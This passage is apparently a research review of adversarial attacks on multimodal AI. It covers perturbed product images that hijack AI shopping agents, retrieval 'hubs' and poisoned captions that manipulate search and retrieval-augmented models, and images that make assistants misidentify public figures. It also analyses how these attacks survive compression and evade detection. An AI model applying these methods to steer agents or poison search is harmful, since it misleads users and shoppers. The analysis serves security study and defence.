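Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered product pictures so that AI shopping agents would click on the attacker's product. The attack worked in 91.9% of cases at 16/255. The success rate fell to 75.2% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and to 82.5% after a slight blur, so at most 82% of the successful attacks survived compression and at most 90% survived blur.

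Without an attack, blur left accuracy unchanged, but JPEG compression reduced it from 100% to 89.3%, so some of the clicks on the attacker's product after compression could be ordinary mistakes. Strong random noise reduced the attack's success rate to 45.7%, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack to 58.5%.

Detectors of AI-generated images have this problem more severely. Some run a picture through an image generator's compression network and measure how accurately the network reconstructs it, since generated pictures are usually reconstructed more accurately than real ones. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) perturbed generated pictures so that they were reconstructed less accurately and passed as real. At perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors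 generally did no better than chance.

JPEG compression at quality 90 weakened these attacks and improved detection slightly. Stronger compression made detection worse again, but it also makes the detectors less accurate on unattacked images, so a detector's failure on a heavily compressed picture is poor evidence that the perturbation survived. Blur had a similar effect.

JPEG compression appeared to make almost no difference in a test of location privacy. In *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) perturbed photographs at 16/255 to stop AI models from working out where they were taken. The protection rate was the net fall in correct answers as a share of the original correct answers. For one open model, InternVL 3.0 72B, the rate at neighbourhood level was 33.3% at JPEG qualities 95 and 75, and 30.0% at quality 50. At street level it was 58.3% at all three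 qualities.

These percentages could come from counts as small as 10 of 30 and 7 of 12, and the fall at neighbourhood level would then be a single photograph. The model is also erratic. In one example, adding a line break to the question changed its answer from San Francisco to Oakland. At the neighbourhood and street levels, a budget of 8/255 protected better than 16/255. The test had no uncompressed condition, so it could not measure any loss between the original file and quality 95.

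### Comparing the tests

The table sets the main results side by side. "Before" refers to the unprocessed image unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Task | Budget | Processing included in the optimisation | Steps applied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause any wrong label (VGG-19) | 1/255 | None | Real Facebook upload | 98.0% | 45.0% |
| Cause any wrong label (VGG-19) | 1/255 | Simulated Facebook | Real Facebook upload | 99.0% | 93.0% |
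| Cause any wrong label (ResNet-50) | 1/255 | Simulated Facebook | Real Facebook upload, then JPEG 75 | 88.5% after Facebook | 39.5% |
| Raise an AI reviewer's scores | Not stated | None | Resizing, then JPEG | +12.19 points | +8.91 points |
| Hide a neighbourhood | 16/255 | None | JPEG 75; JPEG 50 | 33.3% at JPEG 95 | 33.3%; 30.0% |
| Pass a generated image off as real | 2/255 to 8/255 | None | JPEG or blur | Detection at chance from 3/255 or 4/255 | Slightly better detection at JPEG 90 |
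| Make a web agent choose a product | 16/255 | The model's own resizing | JPEG 75; blur | 91.9% | 75.2%; 82.5% |
| Make an image editor refuse | 16/255 | Crops, resizing, blur, JPEG, flips | Simulated screenshot | Over 88% | No loss |
| Make an image editor refuse | 16/255 | Crops, resizing, blur, JPEG, flips | Simulated preview crop | Nearly 100% (OpenAI) | About 72% |

Hardening more than doubled the attack's success after upload to Facebook. This is the clearest effect in the table, because the first two rows differ in almost nothing else. The third row shows the limit of hardening, since that attack was hardened against Facebook's usual compression quality but tested at a coarser one. The protective perturbations were hardened against a wider range of changes, and they withstood most of the later tests.

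The perturbation budget probably explains much of the difference between the Facebook attacks and the rest. Even at high quality, JPEG's rounding errors are close in size to a change of one level but much smaller than a change of 16 levels. In the web-agent tests, increasing the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised success on unprocessed shopping pages from 73.2% to 93.8%. Han and colleagues did not repeat the compression test at the smaller budget, so the budget's effect on survival remains unmeasured.

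A large budget isn't enough on its own. The plain attacks on ImageBind had the same budget as the attack on web agents, but only 5% succeeded after JPEG, compared with 75.2% for the agent attack. The difference in goals may explain part of the gap, because the ImageBind attacks had to make one chosen label beat all the others, whereas the agent attack only had to get one product chosen over the few others on the page. The agent attack was also optimised on pages with different layouts and neighbouring products, which probably made it less dependent on exact pixel positions, even though the optimisation never included JPEG.

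An image editor's filter is easier still to trigger, because the picture only has to look suspicious enough, not outrank anything. Nasery and colleagues add that companies have reason to tolerate false alarms. Success also depends on the network. On Facebook, the hardened minimal attack's success rate was 18 percentage points higher with Inception-v3 than with VGG-19.

Several comparisons across the rows are invalid. The reviewers' 73% is a share of an average score change, while the agents' 82% is an upper limit on a survival rate, so the similar figures don't indicate similar survival. The location test measures a net change in correct answers and starts from compressed images, so its flat line doesn't show that its perturbations are tougher than the agents'. Multiplying the agents' losses from JPEG and blur isn't a valid way to predict the effect of a chain of both, because the researchers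 applied them separately.

Only the Facebook, WeChat and QQ experiments sent images through real social platforms. The image-editor tests used real commercial services, so their results include any processing those services apply to incoming files, but the researchers simulated the screenshots and crops in software. To avoid exposing real shoppers to the altered pictures, Han and colleagues swapped them into web pages inside their own browser. The agents saw real shopping sites, but the pictures had not gone through the recompression or resizing that a shop might apply to a seller's upload.

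## Tests against retrieval systems and live search engines

A perturbation that survives compression and resizing affects a search only if it changes the ranking. Researchers have planted images in collections they control, where one image can rank first for thousands of queries. They have also submitted perturbed queries to live engines such as Bing and Google. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), an early example, perturbed either a stored candidate image or the query. No published study appears to have put a perturbed image on a public web page and measured its rank after a search engine indexed it.

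### One image for thousands of queries

In any large collection, a few items lie close to many others in the embedding space and come up for unrelated queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues deliberately built such "hubs". Their main test used 5,000 photographs from COCO, with 25,000 captions as queries. They made 100 hubs from random photographs, each aimed at the average of 100 captions with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them one at a time.

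With the ImageBind encoder, a hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions on average and in the top ten for 99.0%. The correct photograph ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it. Its top-ten rate barely changed (81.0% before, 79.8% after), because a single planted image pushes every other result down by at most one place.

The attack works because ImageBind places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. A photograph and its correct caption have an average cosine similarity of 0.311. A hub fitted to the average caption has a similarity of 0.392 with captions in general, so it matches a typical caption better than the correct photograph does.

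Image queries are harder to attack because images are already fairly similar to each other. In ImageBind, the average similarity is 0.292 between two random images, compared with 0.014 between a random image and the captions. In a collection of 200 bird photographs searched with other bird photographs, a hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it ranked in the top ten for 87.7%.

When the attacker has the encoder, the perturbation budget matters less than knowing what people search for. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the hub's R@1 on COCO from 85.1% to 62.8%, and quadrupling it to 64/255 raised R@1 only to 91.5%. Hubs fitted to captions from a video dataset ranked first for 35.8% of the COCO captions, while hubs fitted to bird descriptions ranked first for 4.8%.

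An advertiser would probably prefer a hub that appears only for relevant searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built hubs that each targeted one cluster. These hubs came first for every caption in their cluster, but also for 8.6% of captions overall. Hubs built for all captions containing a particular word came first for only 28.6% of those captions, but they reached the top ten for fewer than 1% of captions overall.

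Narrow hubs are also harder to stop. One defence lowers the score of any image that matches too many typical queries. It cut the R@1 of the general hubs from 85.1% to zero, but the narrow cluster hubs still came first for 95.3% of their intended queries. The full defence also has to recompute its statistics whenever the collection changes, which would take a lot of computation for a web index.

### Transfer to an unknown encoder

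In these results, the attacker has the target encoder. To measure transfer, Zhang, Suya and colleagues computed each hub on three encoders and tested it on a fourth. They also tried refining the hub through 100,000 queries to the target, without a stand-in encoder. The table gives the percentage of COCO captions for which the hub ranked first.

| Target encoder | Attacker has the encoder | Transfer from the other three | 100,000 queries |
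|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer version | 84.4 | 76.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

The two high transfer rates arose because ImageBind keeps the core visual encoder of the transformer version of OpenCLIP, so when either model was the target, the attacker's stand-ins included a near-copy of it. For the other two encoders, transfer succeeded at five to ten times the chance rate of 0.02%, or only 25 to 50 captions out of 25,000.

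An attacker therefore needs to guess the target's family of encoders. Zhang, Suya and colleagues consider this realistic because a few public encoders dominate in practice. The guess is more likely to be right when the target is a small company using standard software than when it is Google, which can train its own encoders.

The team also tested Pinecone's image search application. Pinecone states in its documentation that the application uses CLIP, but not which version, so the team guessed and computed a hub on OpenCLIP. They uploaded it with the 200 bird photographs, then searched with other bird photographs. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. With random ranking, an image would come first for 0.5% of queries and reach the top five for 2.5%.

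This test included any resizing the application does before encoding. But the collection was tiny, and the team uploaded the hub directly, so the image never passed through a publishing system or a crawler.

### What processing does to planted images

Zhang, Suya and colleagues report two figures on processing, but neither is a survival rate. They used JPEG compression, blur, colour changes, mirroring, perspective changes and random affine changes, such as shifts and rotations. The first figure, 14.1%, is the average fall across their encoders in how often ordinary search ranked the correct photograph first. This could mean a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. The four encoders averaged 36.0% without processing, so the loss would be about 5 points if the figure is relative and 14 if it is in percentage points.

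The second figure, 24.6%, is the R@1 on ImageBind of new hubs that the team optimised with these transformations included. It corresponds to about 6,150 captions, 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub attracted in the unprocessed collection. There is no figure for how well the plain hubs did after processing, so the experiment shows that a hardened hub can still be effective, but not how much protection the processing gave or how much of that protection hardening removed. The transformations also include mirroring and perspective changes, which a search engine has little reason to apply, so a hub optimised only for compression and resizing might do better.

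Zhu and colleagues compared plain and hardened attacks. They planted images among 10,000 ImageNet photographs and searched with category names, using the common version of CLIP and a perturbation budget of 16/255. To promote an image, they altered it to match ten categories, then counted how often it reached the top ten results. To hide an image, they pushed it away from the categories that describe it, then counted how often it still appeared for the ten most closely related categories.

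Their hardened attack is a simple form of expectation over transformation. At each step it adds random noise, then averages the loss on the image and on a copy shrunk to between 90% and 100% of its size and padded with black. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the image reached the top ten, so higher is better for attacks that promote an image and lower is better for attacks that hide one.

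| Processing | Promoted, plain | Promoted, hardened | Hidden, plain | Hidden, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| JPEG | 0.4 | 60.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.2 | 79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added noise | 91.2 | 99.7 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Rotation | 0.6 | 60.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Shift | 0.5 | 61.9 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Zoom | 0.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 | 0 |

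JPEG compression removed almost all of the promotion achieved by the plain attack, and hardening restored well over half of it, even though the optimisation never simulated JPEG. As with the ImageBind attacks, hardening against one kind of damage seems to help against others. Zhu and colleagues do not state the JPEG quality, so the 60.1% can't be matched to a particular website's settings.

With ten places for each of 1,000 categories, the 10,000 images hold one place each on average. An unaltered image would therefore appear in at most about 10% of the searches for its ten related categories. Compared with that baseline, the plain attack kept images fully hidden after JPEG compression, but a shift restored more than half of their normal visibility.

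Adversarial changes that hide an image from search survive processing better than those that promote one, because hiding requires less precision. A promoted image has to match particular queries, while a hidden one only has to avoid matching queries for its own subject. The same processing can therefore keep a planted advertisement out of the results and still leave a private photograph protected.

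Zhu and colleagues also gave each hidden image a secret keyword, such as "aq1wert", so that its owner could still find it. After JPEG compression, hardened images reached the top ten for their keyword 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for plain ones. The hardened images did much better here than in promotion to ten categories, where the rate was 60.1%, because one target is easier to hit than ten and no genuine photograph closely matches a meaningless string.

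### Paraphrased queries and a different ranking score

An image fitted to one wording of a query may not be retrieved for other wordings. In *Poison once, fool many*, Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues address this with an attack called Collisio. It generates up to 15 variants of a target query, for instance by asking a language model for paraphrases or by captioning the pictures that the search system already returns, and then raises the image's total similarity to all of them. This follows the same principle as expectation over transformation, but varies the wording instead of the image processing.

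The table gives results for a collection of 5,000 COCO photographs at a budget of 8/255. BLIP-2 can rank images by cosine similarity or by a separate image-text matching score. The attacker always optimised for cosine similarity. The last two columns show the best result from any of the tested methods for generating variants.

| Ranking | First, exact query known | First, paraphrase, no variants | First, paraphrase, with variants | Top five, paraphrase, with variants |
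|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine similarity | 100% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| BLIP-2, cosine similarity | 90.8% | 33.7% | 43.0% | 72.9% |
| BLIP-2, matching score | 40.4% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 54.7% |

CLIP was vulnerable even without the variants. BLIP-2, which also searches more accurately, was much less vulnerable. The planted image rarely came first when results were ranked by a score that the attacker had not optimised for, but it still reached the top five for more than half of the paraphrases. A search engine that selects candidates with one score and orders them with another might therefore keep a planted image out of first place but still show it on the first page.

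Lazzaro and colleagues also compressed every image in the collection as a JPEG before encoding it with CLIP. They tried qualities 99, 94 and 89, all milder than the WordPress and Cloudflare defaults. Even quality 99 substantially weakened the attack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, though it helped less as the budget grew. Quality 89 worked best against the largest perturbations, at 24/255. Compression did little harm to ordinary search. On a collection of 1,000 Flickr photographs, the correct image came first for 61.2% of queries without compression, 61.7% at quality 94 and 58.0% at quality 89.

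The effect of quality 99 is surprising because the standard tables round coefficients in steps of only 1 or 2 at that setting. Chroma subsampling could explain part of it, as in the tests by Chudoba and colleagues. The attack is also weaker than its budget suggests. It takes 100 steps, each a hundredth of the budget, so a pixel value changes by the full 4 levels only if every step pushes it in the same direction. Many values probably change much less.

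The attack did not account for JPEG compression. Lazzaro and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about the compression might get around it, and leave that test to future work. Their results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues on the plain attack, but provide no evidence about one designed to survive compression.

### Perturbed queries on live engines

The earliest live tests offered only examples. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) shows perturbed pictures for which Google's image search returned unrelated pictures and keywords. For one picture, the suggested keyword changed from "monochrome" to "tree". The paper does not measure how often the search returned unrelated results.

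Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, ran a much larger test on Bing Visual Search with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker sees only a list of results, with no scores, so the method first turns the list into a number. It gives each of the *K* original results a weight and calculates a loss:

$$\omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(2^{K-j}-1\right)}, \qquad L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \omega_i\,\omega_{p(i)}$$

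Here *p(i)* is the new position of the result originally at position *i*, and the weight for *p(i)* is zero if that result has dropped off the list. With three results, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An unchanged list has a loss of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the original first result falls to second and the other two disappear, the loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If all three disappear, the loss is 0.

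The attacker uses a substitute network to find a direction in which to change the picture. Each step takes two queries, one with the current picture and one with a slightly changed copy. The attacker compares the two losses and moves the picture along that direction or against it. For Bing, the substitute was a standard ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet.

The attack succeeded on 98% of the photographs with an average of 33 queries, or about 16 steps. Bing decoded and resized each picture before it affected the results, so the attacker's feedback already reflected this processing. The attacker didn't need to know or simulate the settings.

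Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful when none of the original top 100 results remained in the new top 100. Their success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the results became irrelevant. Bing's index may hold thousands of pictures of the same subject, so all 100 results can change and still be relevant, as one of their examples shows. They don't report how often a harmless change, such as recompressing the photograph, would also have replaced all 100. The perturbation budget was also large, at about 25/255.

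Li and colleagues warn that Bing updates its engine often, so some of the adversarial images may stop working after a few days. An attacker who submits queries can repeat the attack after an update, but repeating it takes much longer for one who relies on a planted image.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) introduced UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP to build perturbations that push results towards a chosen concept. The paper reports a "general" attack success rate of 53% on Google's image search and about 70% on image search at the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD. Every transferable attack tested fooled a standard ImageNet classifier, but only UnivIntruder succeeded on all the live services, so success against another laboratory model is weak evidence of success against a deployed one.

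### A photograph of Trump that returns Musk

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed a photograph of Donald Trump to match the embedding of a photograph of Elon Musk. Google's reverse image search returned results about Trump for the original photograph and about Musk for the perturbed one. For a perturbed picture of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results.

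The team used an old, simple method, running projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps against several public CLIP models at once, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It also altered the image in varying ways during optimisation to help the attack transfer. The team had no access to the search engines' encoders.

The team measured transfer rates on AI assistants instead of search engines. It perturbed photographs of ten public figures, each towards every one of the other nine, and asked four assistants to name the person in each of the 90 resulting images.

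| Assistant | Named the intended person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Making a person unrecognisable was much easier than passing them off as someone chosen in advance. The search examples fit this pattern, since an engine that returns generic results has matched the image to neither the original person nor anyone else. The swap from Trump to Musk may have been one of the easier cases, because attacks worked better between people of the same gender than across genders, although the comparison is rough with only ten people.

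Transfer depended heavily on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, almost no attack made any of the four assistants name the intended person, while attacks at 16/255 worked substantially better than those at 8/255. An attacker who has the encoder needs a far smaller perturbation. Lazzaro and colleagues showed this on CLIP, where images perturbed by at most 4/255 ranked first for nearly every exact query. An attacker who has to guess the encoder therefore needs a stronger perturbation, which survives processing better but is easier to see. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are visible at high resolution.

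Most of the gain in attack success came in the first 10,000 optimisation steps, and success on Gemini declined slightly after that. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, probably because the assistants could read the text. A search engine that reads text in images may also be harder to fool with a planted advertisement.

The team states that a screenshot of any example in the paper is enough to mislead reverse image search, but gives no success rate. A screenshot resamples the image to its display size, so the claim suggests that the perturbations survive some resizing. However, many devices save screenshots in a lossless format, so the claim is little evidence about JPEG compression.

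### From a misleading query to a planted image

An adversarial image that works as a search query may fail when planted in the index, even if the perturbation survives equally well on both routes. Suppose a perturbed photograph of Trump has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to typical photographs of Musk and 0.3 to other pictures, while genuine photographs of Musk have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. If someone submits the perturbed photograph as a query, photographs of Musk fill the results page because they score highest. If the attacker instead plants it in the index and someone searches with a real photograph of Musk, it scores 0.6 and ranks below all the genuine photographs, which score 0.8.

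Planting an image in search results is harder than misleading a search with a perturbed query, because the planted image has to outrank the target's own pictures, while the query only has to be closer to those pictures than to any others. Tolias and colleagues also tested only perturbed queries, which retrieved results for a private photograph.

A planted image does better in text searches, because it can match a caption better than genuine photographs do. But the experiments used small collections in which few photographs fit each caption, so the planted image had far less competition than it would in a web index. With a budget of 4/255 and no query variants, Lazzaro and colleagues found that the planted image reached BLIP-2's top five for 80.7% of paraphrased queries in a collection of 1,000 Flickr photographs, but only 48.0% in one of 5,000 COCO photographs. The two datasets differ in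 more than size, so the larger collection may account for only part of the drop.

The live tests also provide little evidence about the systems that answer text queries, because an engine may use one encoder for reverse image search and another for text search. Surrounding text and the extra processing steps described earlier also affect only planted images.

Researchers have described in detail how adversarial images could be planted online for a search engine to collect, but they have not tested this on a live engine. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) considers an image-hosting site that perturbs its own pictures and waits for a search engine to crawl them. The researchers ran the attack on their own search engine. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested a shopping agent by replacing one product's picture in a screenshot of Amazon's search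 results, so the replacement picture did not go through Amazon's image processing or ranking.

A live test would need unaltered images for comparison, because engines sometimes fail to find those too. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) submitted 399 unaltered pictures from Wikimedia Commons to Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex. In the results that list pages containing the picture, the first result had a precision of 0.82 on Google and 0.83 on Yandex.

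Researchers could run such a test without misleading anyone by using secret keywords like those of Zhu and colleagues. They could publish different pictures on similar pages, leaving some clean and adding plain or hardened perturbations to others. Each perturbation would be optimized to make its picture match a meaningless string that appears nowhere in the text. After using reverse image search to confirm that the engine had indexed each picture, the researchers could search for the strings to see whether any perturbation still influenced the ranking. The test would not measure effects on popular queries.

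## What a survival rate says about the threat to image search

A perturbation can survive every processing step and users may still never see the image. The search engine first has to find and index the image. The perturbation then has to work on the engine's encoder, though the attacker may have computed it on a different network. The image also has to score above the genuine matches and keep its rank after the engine applies its other ranking signals.

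### Survival as one step in a chain

The probability that a planted image succeeds is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones went well:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(I)\;P(S\mid I)\;P(T\mid I,S)\;P(O\mid I,S,T)\;P(K\mid I,S,T,O)$$

*I* means that the engine indexes the image, *S* means that the perturbation survives processing, and *T* means that it transfers to the engine's encoder. *O* means that the image outranks the genuine matches on similarity, and *K* means that it keeps its rank when the engine also uses other signals.

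With invented probabilities of 80%, 60%, 25%, 30% and 50%, where 60% is the survival rate, the attack has a 1.8% chance of success. Perfect survival would raise that only to 3%, while a survival rate of 6% would cut it to 0.18%. The survival rate therefore sets an upper limit on the attack's success, but a high rate is weak evidence that the attack works.

Published rates are difficult to use in the chain because most of them combine several steps. For instance, the 60.1% that Zhu and colleagues report for hardened images after JPEG compression already includes the competition from 10,000 other photographs. Multiplying it by a separate probability of outranking those photographs would count the competition twice.

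*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a shorter chain, both step by step and as a whole. It tested pictures edited to mislead AI systems that look up an image before answering a question. In a collection of 30,000 images, with CLIP as the search encoder, the edited picture ranked first for 66.75% of questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the edited picture, it gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 46.4%. The lowest rate measured for the whole chain with that model, among systems that compare the question directly with the images, was 46.35%. That figure presumably comes from CLIP, which retrieved the edited picture least often of the three encoders tested. If so, the two steps behaved as if they were independent.

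### When many attempts help

A low success rate per image may not protect a search engine, because an attacker can publish many images. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* images succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 5% per image, 60 uploads give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because every copy goes through the same pipeline and encoder. If the engine's thumbnail step destroys one perturbation, it will probably destroy others made the same way. The table compares three situations in which a single image succeeds 5% of the time. In the middle one, there is a 10% chance that the attacker guessed the engine's settings correctly. If the guess is right, each image works half the time, and if it is wrong, none works.

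| Images published | Independent outcomes | One guess about the settings | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 10% | 5% |

An attacker can regain most of the advantage by preparing images for different possible settings. Suppose the engine uses one of ten equally likely settings and the attacker prepares six images for each. The six images made for the real setting each have a 50% chance of succeeding, so at least one succeeds 98% of the time. This only works if the real setting is among the ten.

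In transfer tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, the encoder, which was shared by every hub in a test, affected the results far more than the picture that carried the perturbation. A hub came first for an average of 76.9% of captions against ImageBind, but only 0.1% against the ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP. Results varied little between the 100 hubs in each test, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 0.2 points. Even if 60 hubs each came first for a different 0.1% of captions against OpenCLIP, together they would reach only 6%.

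Publishing in bulk also attracts attention. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks. If each upload carried a 3% risk of getting the attacker's account closed, 60 uploads would have an 84% chance of closing it.

People who perturb their own photographs to keep them out of search results are more likely to be identified the more photographs they post, because one recognisable photograph may be enough. If each of 60 photographs has an independent 95% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them stay hidden is only about 5%.

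### How much similarity an attack can lose

Survival in search is a matter of degree. Processing usually removes part of the similarity that the attacker gained, and the image still ranks first if the remainder exceeds the best genuine match. An attack with similarity *a* to a query, competing against a genuine match with similarity *g*, can lose a share of up to

$$1 - \frac{g}{a}$$

The ImageBind measurements in earlier sections give very different margins. In the table, the genuine match is the average similarity of a photograph to its correct label or caption.

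| Attack | Similarity to target | Genuine match | Loss it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, aimed at one label | 0.77 | 0.29 | 62% |
| Hardened, aimed at one label | 0.36 | 0.29 | 19% |
| Hub, aimed at captions in general | 0.392 | 0.311 | 21% |

An attack that reached a similarity of 0.96 could lose 70% of it and still succeed. But a large margin doesn't guarantee that an attack will survive. In the tests by Zhang, Jha and colleagues, JPEG removed 78% of the plain attacks' similarity, and nearly all of them failed. The hardened attacks started with a much smaller margin but lost none of it.

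A general hub can never have a large margin over genuine matches, because captions differ from one another and no image can be very close to all of them. Zhang, Suya and colleagues calculated that even the exact centre of the captions has an average similarity of only 0.454 to them. A perfect hub could therefore lose 31% of its similarity before it fell level with a typical genuine match. A hub aimed at fewer queries can lose more before that happens.

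The margin also shrinks as the index grows, because the attacker has to beat the best genuine match, not the average one. If similarities for genuine matches are normally distributed around 0.311 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 10 matches would typically score about 0.36, the best of 100 about 0.39 and the best of 1,000 about 0.41. A hub at 0.392 could lose about 9% of its similarity and still rank first against 10 genuine matches, but it could lose almost nothing against 100. Against 1,000, it would usually be outranked even without any processing. The real spread may differ, but a popular search on the web has far more than 1,000 genuine matches.

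### How text can bury the image

A search engine that also reads the text around a picture makes the image's margin matter less. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, model such a system with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\cos(q,\text{image}) + (1-\alpha)\,\cos(q,\text{text})$$

Here *q* is the query's embedding and α is the weight of the image. The text is a caption, a set of tags or the image's alt text. Search engines don't publish how they combine these signals, but the formula shows how a perturbed image can have the highest similarity score and still rank low.

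Suppose a genuine result's text has a similarity of 0.7 to the query. The hub has an accurate caption about something else, with a similarity of 0.219, which is ImageBind's average for two random texts. Compared with the genuine result, the hub scores 0.081 higher on the image and 0.481 lower on the text, so it ranks first only if the image counts for more than 86% of the score. The plain attack aimed at one label scores 0.48 higher on the image, so it could still rank first with a text weight of up to about half, if it reached the encoder unprocessed.

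An attacker who controls the web page can write text that matches the query. The text then no longer counts against the image, and even a small gain in image similarity could decide the ranking. But the attacker could also leave the image unchanged and rely on the misleading text.

### Attacks that need no fragile pixels

Some researchers doubt that attackers are limited by whether adversarial images survive processing, because easier methods don't depend on exact pixel values. Edemacu and Shokri tested one of these methods, metadata poisoning, on systems that retrieve pictures with captions and pass both to a language model. They left every image unchanged and planted one caption containing a false claim for each question. They had a language model write candidate captions with the claim, discarded those whose embeddings were too far from the image's, and kept the one closest to the question.

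On 2,511 questions, the planted caption reached the top two results 89.1% of the time with CLIP and 94.1% with OpenCLIP. Rewording the questions made almost no difference. On another set of 230 questions, where only the first result counted, the rate with CLIP was 40.4%. With a third encoder, SigLIP, the rate was 11.4% on the larger set and 86.5% on the smaller one, so the danger depends heavily on the data and the model.

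Edemacu and Shokri report that the language models then repeated the attacker's claim in 24% to 92% of cases. Some of these matches were probably accidental, because in one combination the success rate was 50.0% even though the system had retrieved the planted caption for only 40.4% of questions. The retrieval figures are the better guide for search. JPEG compression and resizing don't affect them, because captions are text.

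Liang and colleagues' method visibly changes the picture but keeps its subject. One model writes an instruction for the smallest edit that would make a wrong answer look right, an image generator makes the edit, and another model checks the result. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the edit would alter only the foot. About 73% of edits passed the check on the first attempt. The attacker needs no access to the search encoder or the model that answers.

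The edited pictures stayed close to the originals in embedding space, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for 98.9% of a sample of 180 pairs. Among 30,000 images, the edited picture ranked first for 67% to 88% of questions, depending on the encoder and the collection. The whole attack succeeded 40% to 65% of the time, a range that includes versions of the system that searched machine-written captions.

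Liang and colleagues did not test compression or resizing. A visible edit should survive both about as well as the rest of the picture, but a detail as small as a toe could disappear in a thumbnail.

The test collections also gave the edited photographs little competition, because they were filled with everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr, few of which would have been relevant to the test questions. With CLIP on COCO, the rate at which the edited photograph ranked first fell from 88.65% among 1,000 images to 66.75% among 30,000. On the web, it would also have to compete with the original and many similar photographs.

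### What an invisible change still offers

A visible edit can mislead someone who is looking for roosters because the picture remains relevant to the search. It can't make a shoe advertisement appear for "garden furniture" unless the advertisement shows garden furniture, whereas a perturbation can match a picture of anything to any query. Zhang, Suya and colleagues argue for keeping the perturbation small so that the attacker's message stays readable and the image doesn't look suspicious to users or to people who inspect it. An attacker who only wants to ruin the results can use a stronger, more visible perturbation.

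Inspection matters most where someone reviews uploads, as on a marketplace or in a picture archive. A moderator would probably notice a shoe advertisement captioned "garden furniture". The same advertisement with a faint perturbation and an honest caption would look ordinary, but the caption would lower its rank in any engine that reads text. The perturbation is therefore most useful in systems that rank by the image alone. It could also help where a model writes the captions, as in some of the systems that Liang and colleagues attacked, because the attacker's own text is not used there, but it would have to mislead the captioning model.

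*How stealthy is stealthy?* lists visible noise, image processing and automated detection as three factors that can decide whether an attack works in practice. These factors conflict because making a perturbation more robust to compression tends to make it easier to see.

Visible edits can also pass some inspections. A forgery detector caught only 3.89% of 180 edited pictures, and checks on the captions a model wrote for them caught 22.78%. Liang and colleagues don't report whether people noticed the edits, but someone who doesn't know how many toes a rooster has would have little reason to question a picture that shows the wrong number.

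Attackers can alter both the image and the text of a listing. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, consider a seller who can edit only their own listing. Their method rewrites the description to appeal to an AI shopping agent and perturbs the picture by up to 8/255 so that it matches a phrase such as "best" followed by the product category. The method averages the gradient over random crops to handle different input sizes. Jiang and colleagues report that this combination steered agents better than earlier methods and led to 70% fewer detections. They count a detection when a detector picks the altered listing as the most suspicious on the page.

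Even this seller can see what users ask for and refines the description by watching how the target agent responds to each version. A seller on a real marketplace may not be able to do either.

### What a benchmark allows that a merchant can't do

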